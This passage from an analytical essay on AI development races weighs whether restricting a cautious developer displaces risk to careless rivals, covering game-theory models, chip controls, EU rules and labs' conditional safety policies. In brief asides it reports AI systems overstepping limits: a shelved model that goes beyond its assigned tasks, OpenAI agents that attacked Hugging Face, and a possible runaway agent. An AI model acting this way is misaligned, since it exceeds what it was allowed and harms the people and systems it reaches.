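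With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, A's safety is 0.8, as in the table. If A's capability then falls by 0.2, its lead halves, its safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster triples to 0.6. A still wins, so the leakage rate is zero. The extra danger comes entirely from A, which takes fewer precautions to stay ahead.

A much larger handicap returns the risk to 0.2. If A loses 0.8, B leads by 0.4 and wins with a safety level of 0.8. The teams in this model have the same values and differ only in capability, so B becomes as careful as A was once it has the same lead. The displacement objection assumes that B would stay careless. Which assumption is right depends on why a developer has weak safeguards. A developer that cuts corners to catch up may stop when it gets ahead, but one whose managers or government don't take the danger seriously may not. No developer with weak safeguards has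 yet held a long lead in AI, so there is no direct evidence either way.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk as it stands before anyone knows which team is ahead. Their model draws the capability of each of the n teams at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means capability matters more than cutting corners. The percentages below are for μ = 1, and the formulas apply when μ is small.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
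|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − μ/(en) | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 1 − μn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk, and more teams usually increase it. The risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capabilities or everyone's depends on the model's parameters. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in a similar model that public information is less risky than private information. States that learn they are close together cut safety drastically, but those that learn they are far apart compete less, and the second effect is larger. Publishing the results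 of capability tests could therefore reduce competition in a race with a clear leader but intensify it in a close race.

### A laggard that gambles

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a shorter lead means more risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), identifies conditions under which a close race is safer. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time, moving from level 1 to level 3. In each period, a state can wait or deploy. Deploying the most powerful version it knows how to build is risky, but a state that has learned more can get the same performance more safely. In one example, deploying the same version carries an 11 percent risk of disaster at level 1 and a 1 percent risk at level 2. At level 3, a state can deploy without risk.

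Stafford and colleagues find that a gap is riskier than a tie only when the laggard's enmity, multiplied by its crude technology's chance of success, is high. A laggard that badly wants to win, and whose crude technology has a fair chance of working, will take the 11 percent risk. Closing the gap makes this race safer, because the laggard can then compete at 1 percent and has less reason to gamble. But a laggard that is less hostile, or whose technology is too poor to win, waits while it is behind and deploys only after catching up, so the race is more dangerous without a gap.

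Slowing the leader is not necessarily safe when the laggard is desperate. Stafford and colleagues compare a laggard that is behind with one that has learned enough to catch up. A restriction on the leader's research instead closes the gap by leaving the leader with less knowledge, so that both states have only the crude version. The paper therefore gives more support to helping a desperate laggard than to holding back the leader. Stafford and colleagues are wary even of helping the laggard, and suggest that reducing enmity may be more effective than trying to manage the gap.

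*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one type of technology. When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow.

Sharing safety research can also backfire. In an example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful versions when the risk of each attempt is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, neither deploys while there is a gap between them. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore increase the overall danger by leading both states to deploy. With higher enmity, states deploy risky technology anyway, so the same improvement is more likely to help.

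### When regulation helps a whole population of developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread because others copy them. In its main simulations, 100 developers race in pairs over a series of rounds. Safe developers take precautions that slightly reduce their payoff in every round. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and move v times as fast, but each has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Some developers start safe and then copy their rival's previous move.

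When the prize is large and close, developers as a group do better if everyone is safe and

p > 1 − 1/v.

If everyone is unsafe, they all finish v times as fast, but only a share 1 − p keep their winnings. The group benefits from being unsafe only if v(1 − p) is greater than 1.

Safe development spreads by itself only at a higher level of danger:

p > 1 − 1/(3v).

The 3 comes from how developers share the prize. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, for a total of 1.5 prizes across the two races. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of 0.5. Cutting corners therefore earns three times as much, before counting the extra speed and the risk of disaster.

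If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent:

| Chance of disaster for an unsafe developer | Better for developers as a group | What spreads | Effect of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development | None |
| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe development | Helps |
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development | Can do harm |

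If the prize is far off, the income from each round matters more than winning, and safe development spreads more easily. Han and colleagues think regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in that situation.

Their measure of welfare is the average payoff to developers. That is reasonable when the disaster is a failed product launch, but not when it kills people outside the race. Regulators following the bottom row of the table would tolerate a 30 percent chance of disaster because surviving developers finish sooner. The risk at which regulation starts to help must be far lower when a disaster would harm the public.

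In the basic model, regulation gives every unsafe developer the same chance of being caught. A rule that covered only some developers would leave the others with the full reward for cutting corners. In the middle row, where unsafe development is most rewarding, developers the rule didn't cover would have reason to continue, and those it did cover would have reason to move beyond its reach. The displacement objection is strongest in this row, but a rule that covered everyone would also do the most good there.

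### What people did when they fell behind

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs as rival companies. In each round they chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

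The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, while a single round paid 2.4 at most. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90 percent chose unsafe development about as often as those who faced 60 percent. Players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either. These failures prompted the exploratory analysis that produced the finding in the paper's title.

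The clearest pattern was that players followed their opponents. Among players who had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development were 83 percent higher if their opponent had just chosen it (p = 0.002). For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, that raises the probability of an unsafe choice from 50 to about 65 percent.

The effect of falling behind was smaller and less certain. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by 34 percent, which would take a 50 percent probability to about 57 percent. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant when the analysis excluded players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). The pattern reversed after a player's own unsafe choice, when players further ahead were more likely to make another. Simpler analyses, in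 which position had the same effect in every situation, also gave weak evidence that the player in front made more unsafe choices.

Players' positions in the experiment came from their earlier choices rather than being assigned, and unsafe choices moved them forward, so it is hard to separate the effect of position from a player's habits. The experiment also had no group without a rival, and a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. A better test of handicapping would start randomly chosen players a step or two behind and make a disaster hurt both players. Until someone runs that test, the existing experiment is weak evidence that a handicapped developer will take less care. It is somewhat better evidence that one developer's caution, or lack of it, encourages the same in a rival.

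### Harms that one developer can impose on everyone

The additive break-even formula doesn't apply if a catastrophe depends only on the least careful developer. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed goods with this structure, which he called weakest-link goods, where the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets. For example, a sea wall around an island protects it only as well as the lowest section does, so raising the other sections doesn't help.

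In the model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player decides how freely its technology may act. Looser limits make the technology stronger, but a disaster occurs if the loosest limits anyone chooses cross an unknown threshold. A player that is stricter than its most reckless rival is less likely to win and doesn't make anyone safer, so it loosens its limits to match. In equilibrium all the players are equally reckless, and only the preferences of the most reckless one determine how reckless they can be. Because the players compete, this result is much less encouraging than Hirshleifer's finding, which Polborn cites, that people contribute considerably more to a weakest-link good than to an ordinary public good.

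In this model, holding the cautious player to stricter limits doesn't reduce the danger, because the least careful player imposes the same risk either way. The restriction lowers the cautious player's chance of winning, but it doesn't make disaster more likely unless it also leads the rival to loosen its limits further.

Polborn disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues about how the number of competitors affects danger. In Polborn's model, a race is most dangerous with two competitors, as long as they care more about surviving than about winning, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins a crowded race. The benefit of becoming slightly more reckless is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of competitors; this value is 0.25 for two competitors and 0.16 for five. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, later reached the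 opposite result with a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In that model, spreading the same resources over more firms makes the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks) more dangerous. Models therefore give little general guidance on whether driving a developer out of a race makes the race safer.

An actor can impose a risk on the rest without being careless. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg used the term "unilateralist's curse" for situations in which several well-meaning actors can each do something that affects everyone, and each decides separately whether it is wise. The most optimistic one acts, and it may be the most optimistic only because it made the largest mistake. Suppose that releasing a certain model would be a disaster, and that each of five developers has an independent 10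 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

Restricting one of the five reduces that to 34 percent, so a partial restriction has some value here, unlike in Polborn's model. But if the restricted team joins a new company whose managers have a 30 percent chance of making the mistake, the total rises to 54 percent. Moving a decision from careful managers to ones with poor judgment can therefore undo the benefit, even if the number of developers doesn't increase.

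When one developer can determine the outcome, even a small leakage rate may reverse a restriction's effect. For example, a cautious developer's next system might have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The same system built by a less careful rival would have a 10 percent chance, but the rival can't build it without a few key researchers it lacks. A restriction stops the cautious developer, and 5 percent of its work moves to the rival. With λ = 0.05 and ρ = 10, the additive formula gives λρ = 0.5, so the restriction appears to halve the expected harm. But if the researchers who move are the ones the rival needed, the rival can build the system, and the actual risk rises from 1 to 10 percent.

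| What the less careful rival can do | Risk without the restriction | Risk with the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot build the system even with the displaced researchers | 1% | 0% |
| Can build it only with the displaced researchers | 1% | 10% |
| Can build it anyway | 10% to 10.9% | 10% |

Displaced work matters most when it takes the rival over the threshold at which it could cause a catastrophe. Leakage that leaves the rival below that threshold causes no catastrophe, and further leakage after the rival has crossed it may add little risk. So a few researchers who know how to finish a system could matter more than millions of customers who use an ordinary chatbot.

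In the bottom row, displacement hardly matters because the rival would go ahead with or without the restriction. If the two developers' accidents are independent, the risk without a restriction is 10.9 percent, and stopping the cautious developer lowers it by 0.9 percentage points. If both would set off the same hidden danger, as in Polborn's model, the risk is 10 percent either way. The restriction therefore has little benefit in this situation, but it doesn't cause the danger either. Only a measure that affects the rival would make a large difference.

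### Would a rival slow down too?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did the same. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, ask why such firms still might not stop. In their model, two firms advance a technology, and the danger at any moment depends on the firm that is further ahead. The danger ends only when both stop, and neither can restart.

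A firm has reason to continue while the percentage growth in its profits exceeds the chance of disaster. If another year of development would raise its profits by 8 percent and carries a 3 percent risk of disaster, it continues. Once the risk exceeds 8 percent, it would rather stop, even if it expected its rival not to advance. When both firms can see each other's decisions, neither goes beyond this point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

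In this model, stopping the cautious firm early doesn't stop its rival, which still finds the risk worth taking, but stopping it later can lead the rival to stop too. The result depends on the rival seeing the decision quickly and fearing the disaster as much as the cautious firm does. If firms are slow to learn of each other's decisions, each prefers to stop second and waits for proof that the other has stopped, so the technology advances further than either wants. If each thinks the other will very likely never stop, both race until disaster strikes.

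Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a firm committing to caution first. In their model, competitors respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too, which makes the whole race safer, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. If that is right, restricting the cautious developer would make its rivals more cautious instead of shifting AI development to them. But rivals have to believe the commitment, and they may trust a law more than a company's promise. This is an argument against Mike Johnson's preference for voluntary slowdowns over a compulsory one.

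When there are only a few firms, giving each more resources makes the system they eventually build safer, because they can do more safety work. A limit on computing power could therefore make that system more dangerous, even though it would arrive later. When there are many firms, extra resources make the system more dangerous instead.

### Testing the assumptions

Handicapping A was so harmful in the worked example because only the winner built an AI. If both teams build one and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. Slowing A then changes the order in which they finish but not the risk, and stopping A altogether lowers the risk to 0.5. The assumption that both teams finish fits today's AI industry better than a race with one winner, since several companies sell models that are months apart in capability.

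A single-winner model would be more realistic if the first very advanced system gave its owner lasting control over everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews reasons to doubt that it would. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against an opponent with superintelligent AI, and other scholars expect spies to erode any lead. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A rival that isn't racing has less reason to cut corners when the leader slows down. Even a temporary lead could matter, though, if the leader used it to build defences before others had the same capability.

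The assumption that safety always slows developers down is too strong. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that teams may need some kinds of safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is an example, since a model that goes beyond its assigned tasks is dangerous and hard to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic also lost time after their accidents in 2026, because they paused some of their training. Other precautions, such as months of testing before a release, do slow developers down.

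If precautions slow a developer only slightly, a handicap is much less likely to change the winner. Suppose each unit of safety reduces speed by only a tenth of a unit. A's score becomes 1.0 − 0.08 = 0.92 and B's becomes 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55. A can now lose almost 0.37 of its capability before B wins, instead of 0.1. Scott Alexander estimates that testing and disclosure rules would add about 2 percent to training costs. This suggests that ordinary safety rules are closer to this case, while a halt to training is closer to the original one.

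Armstrong and colleagues also treat each team's capability as independent of the others', whereas followers in AI benefit from copying the leader. In the original example, B wins by 0.1 when A loses 0.2. If B loses more than half as much as A because it has less to copy, A still wins and the risk stays at 0.2. When the teams choose their own safety, B's dependence on A reduces the added risk but does not eliminate it unless B loses as much as A. If B loses exactly half as much, A's lead falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 0.4, compared with 0.6 if B loses nothing.

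## Which restrictions are hardest to escape?

Limits on advanced chips are the hardest restriction to escape for anyone training a leading model, because training takes thousands of these chips and very few companies can make them. People who only want to use a model can escape almost any restriction once they can download an equivalent. The designs below differ in whether they reduce leakage, delay substitutes, or improve safeguards wherever the activity moves.

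| Design | How it limits displacement | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Market-access rules | Hold foreign sellers to the same standard, which lowers the hazard ratio | Can't reach weights that people have already downloaded |
| Chip controls | Lengthen the lag | Give China more reason to make its own chips |
| Conditional promises | Make a developer wait only when little would move | One careless rival can release everyone from the promise |
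| Joint restraint | Lowers leakage, since rivals stop too | Hard to verify, and risky under competition law |
| Safer substitutes | Lower the hazard ratio for displaced users | Dangerous users can pick something else |

### Rules that come with market access

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. If a European customer leaves an American company for a Chinese one, the same law should therefore apply to the Chinese company.

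Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to businesses that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses what the law calls systemic risk, its developer must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, tell the developer to withdraw it from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

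Open-weight models under a free licence get lighter treatment. Their developers need not supply the technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU, though the copyright and training-data duties still apply. They lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk, but the threshold can miss a capable model that was cheap to train. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active at a time. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, that took

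6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or a third of the threshold. The Commission can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, and newer Chinese models are much larger. But followers who learn from a leader need less computing power to reach the same capability, so a threshold based on computing power tends to catch the leader first.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe. Even if companies move their factories elsewhere, they have to comply with EU rules to sell to European consumers. If making a separate European version costs more than it saves, they follow the European rule everywhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a small example, a single document written to meet both California's law on advanced models and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic has also published a separate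 compliance framework for the two jurisdictions, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI. EU rules don't fully explain these documents, because California requires them too, and publishing a plan is a modest requirement.

Rules about training should be harder to escape than rules about features. A developer trains a leading model once, so a precaution taken during training protects users in every region. But a feature is easy to switch off in one region, as Apple and Meta did in the EU. Companies have also influenced governments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first in 2023, and say these frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Such laws shift little AI development to less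 careful companies, because they mostly require what the leading companies already do.

Control over market access stops working once people have downloaded a model's weights. A developer with no European customers has little to lose by ignoring the Commission. A fine may discourage its next release, and the Commission can press a hosting site to remove the model, but neither affects copies on private computers. Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its licence, as Meta did with Llama's vision models, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans takes on the developer's duties. The rule doesn't stop a criminal who has a copy. A regulator therefore has to act before a dangerous open-weight model is released, and it can do so only if the developer cares about access to Europe.

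### Limits on chips

Chip controls can limit a less careful developer even if it doesn't want customers in the countries that impose them. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These controls are hard to evade because few companies can supply the restricted products. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns, and has never been allowed to ship one to China.

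There is good evidence that the controls have held Chinese developers back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek, encouraged by the authorities, had tried and failed to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. The leading American laboratories' sixteenfold advantage in computing power is also consistent with the controls having worked, although American companies' greater spending explains some of it.

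The controls have several gaps. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide for any single figure to be reliable. Chinese companies have also rented advanced chips in other countries, which was largely legal until the United States began to restrict it in November 2026. American policy has also wavered. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

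Huawei's chips are a slower way around the restrictions. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips, with an Nvidia system of 72 chips. Huawei's system delivered about 300 petaflops (a measure of computing speed), compared with 180 for Nvidia's, but used nearly four times as much electricity. Each Huawei chip was about a third as fast as its Nvidia counterpart. A country with plenty of electricity can make up for weak chips by using more of them, provided it can make enough. A senior American export official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C alone in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, which conflicts with the official's estimate, but output was clearly growing.

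The formula used earlier, in which each doubling of the ratio of computing power adds 3.25 months to the American lead, gives an idea of what the leaks cost. If smuggling and renting gave Chinese developers a quarter more computing power than they would otherwise have, the lead before any copying would shrink by

3.25 × log₂(1.25) ≈ 1 month.

The same formula explains why Dario Amodei called for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls in the same essay. If only American laboratories gave up half their computing power, they would lose 3.25 months of their lead. If new controls also halved China's computing power, the lead would not change. A government could slow its own developers this way without helping the followers.

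But the controls give Beijing a stronger reason to pay for a Chinese supply chain, and they stop working once that supply chain works. Nobody knows how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused, because China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022. The controls also don't make Chinese developers more careful, and a laboratory short of computing power may cut its safety tests before its training runs. They make joint restraint harder to negotiate too, because Chinese commentators already see American talk of safety as a way to keep China behind.

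The controls can delay a Chinese equivalent of a withheld model, but they can do little to limit its use once the Chinese developer has published the weights, because users can run the model on a few chips, including older ones.

### Anthropic's conditional promises

A developer can also limit displacement by restricting itself only when its rivals do. Anthropic moved to this approach in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy that governs its most dangerous models.

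Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would need. Anthropic pledged to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, the company most associated with caution, gave the displacement objection as its reason. It argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

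The old pledge always had exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would admit how high the risk was and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund explain that, until 2026, Anthropic started from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

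Appendix A of the current version, dated July 2026, describes three situations in which rivals' conduct matters:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
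| Every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that strong argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The promises to delay don't cover a less advanced model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but Anthropic separately promises to keep its existing protections against that, whatever its rivals do.

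These promises fit the break-even arithmetic well. When Anthropic is clearly ahead, the lag is long and displaced users have no comparable model to switch to. When every competitor is careful, the hazard ratio is close to 1, so displacement can't make things much worse. Anthropic therefore promises to wait in the two cases where the displacement objection is weakest. When several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which fairly describes the industry in 2026, Anthropic doesn't promise to pause, only to "strongly consider" it.

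A close, careless rival doesn't by itself make a pause harmful, since a delay still reduces harm if λρ is below 1. Appendix A doesn't take λρ into account. Its requirement that every competitor be able to show that its risks are contained is also hard to meet, because the least careful laboratory can release Anthropic from its promise without intending to. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 80 percent chance of being able to show this, the chance that all five could would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

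Anthropic has placed some restrictions on itself. If it judges industry-wide AI risk to be high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If its small contribution is a major reason for going ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the decision. The company must also admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms.

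Those obstacles matter because developers who consider only their own marginal risk can all be misled at once. In the earlier example, five developers each have a 10 percent chance of making a disastrous mistake. Stopping any one of them lowers the total risk from 41 to 34 percent, so each can truthfully report that it adds less than 7 points. If all five go ahead on that basis, the public faces a 41 percent risk that no company considers its own. Only a rule that covers all five can remove that risk, and Anthropic itself concludes that the best solution is probably for outside bodies to govern every frontier developer.

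### The dispute over Anthropic's change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, thinks the old pledge was a mistake from the start because nobody could know years in advance which safeguards a future model would need, and a rigid promise might commit the company to costly, useless measures. He also thought that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. He wrote that things might be different if governments were willing to regulate AI like nuclear power, but that they were not.

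His most interesting argument is that a company can describe danger more frankly if doing so won't force it to stop. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop, which gave its staff a strong reason to conclude that no model had. Anthropic tries to use this freedom to be frank in its new policy, which requires a public Risk Report every three to six months. The reports also cover models that only its own staff use, if those models pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

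Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence to show governments, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, yet a long laboratory trial did not establish that the risk was high. One company also could not put in place some of the safeguards that the most advanced models might need. RAND, a research organization, considers the level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

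In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a widely read critique on his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts part of this. He doesn't think Anthropic should have paused merely because it once said it would, and he credits it for announcing the change before it had to break the promise. But he objects that people had relied on the promise when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Mowshowitz that he had been assured by Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, conceded that the early text and many employees' statements had made the pledge seem far more ironclad than it was.

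Mowshowitz's most relevant criticism for displacement is that Anthropic has endorsed the logic of racing. If the most cautious company announces that stopping alone is pointless, other companies become less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and those who never wanted to slow down feel justified. He expects "you should see the other guy" to become an excuse for going ahead however great the danger. He also objects that the old clause applied when another developer reached a dangerous capability first, whereas Anthropic is now willing to get there first. Anthropic's promise in Appendix A to wait if it is clearly ahead partly addresses this objection, but the objection still holds in a close race.

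Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Its partial suspension of training in the summer of 2026 hardly qualifies, but it shows that Anthropic will sometimes stop even when no rule forces it to. Williams and Freund never thought Anthropic was likely to honour the old pledge, so they worry less about losing it. They agree with Mowshowitz that a company which believes only collective action can work should campaign for it much harder than Anthropic had. Amodei's September essay partly met that demand.

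### Do clauses about rivals make a race more likely?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also take their rivals' conduct into account, in quite different ways.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the framework singled out this clause.

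Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows comparisons with rivals in ordinary decisions. When Google decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it can consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. Google reasons that if similar models are available with few protections, releasing another adds little risk. It can also accept its security against theft as adequate if that security matches what others apply to similar models. The framework doesn't require Google to announce publicly that such a comparison decided the outcome, or to do better than the rival by any margin. Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem", because one company's precautions are worth much less if others don't take them. That is true of theft, since a spy who can't steal one company's model may be able to steal an equally good one from another.

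If every developer followed OpenAI's clause and judged its rivals correctly, the clause could not start a race to the bottom. The developer with the weakest safeguards could never invoke the clause, because no rival's safeguards would be weaker, and the others would have to keep theirs stronger than that developer's. They could still weaken their safeguards a lot if the lowest standard were set by a developer that does not follow the clause, such as one that publishes dangerous model weights with no safeguards.

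Mistakes about other developers' safeguards are a greater danger. Suppose two developers have safeguards at level 4 on a five-point scale, and each underestimates the other by one level. If each may match what it believes the other does, both drop to 3, misjudge each other again and drop to 2. If each must stay half a level above its estimate, they fall by half a level at a time. They stop falling only if the required margin is at least as large as the error. OpenAI's clause doesn't set the size of the margin, but it requires rigorous confirmation, which should keep the error small. Google's comparisons require neither a margin nor rigorous confirmation. In both cases, independent tests of every developer's safeguards would help more than better wording, because they would make companies less likely to underestimate each other.

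There is little evidence on whether these clauses have made companies less careful. Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering more transparency in return. Anthropic broadened its escape clause in October 2024, Google called security a collective problem in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause two months later. This sequence doesn't show whether the companies copied one another or all responded to the same competition.

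Since then, some companies have moved the other way. In April 2026, Google adopted a higher standard of security against theft for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework and applying tougher safeguards to its latest models, after its agents attacked Hugging Face and tests suggested that Astra might have critically dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's own accidents seem to have influenced it more than its competitors' weak safeguards did.

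A conditional promise can excuse a lack of restraint, but it can also encourage restraint, because a rival that knows Anthropic will match its safeguards has less to fear from adopting them. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, two firms can stop at the same point if each sees quickly that the other has stopped. Conditional promises also require companies to see what their rivals are doing, and most of that information now comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers a highly capable model and omits important information from its public version, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

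### Slowing down together

Proposals for companies to slow down together gained support in 2026, from the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July to Amodei's essay in September. Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, having the industry coordinate its pace, and seeking cooperation between governments. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company don't slow it down, but they could make conditional promises verifiable, so a rival would no longer have to guess whether Anthropic had really stopped a training run.

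Coordinating the pace of AI development is legally dangerous. Since 1890, American competition law has banned agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to produce less, or later, is close to the standard example. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself could be the harm. The four consumers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down still have to show that the agreement existed. Public statements by several chief executives in favour of a slowdown do not necessarily amount to an agreement, and neither do separate policies like Appendix A.

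Congress could remove the problem by requiring the slowdown or by exempting it from competition law. Either would also deal with companies that refuse to join. Under a voluntary pact among careful companies, less careful ones could still take their customers. The pact therefore has the same weakness as a restriction on one company, though the effect would take longer to appear if the members included every company close to the lead. The members would also have a commercial interest in setting a pace that suited them, which smaller companies such as Cohere fear.

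Even an American law would not cover China. The two governments have reached narrow understandings on AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the most advanced systems, Axios reported. The channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack by the other, but it does not limit what either country may train, so by itself it does not reduce displacement.

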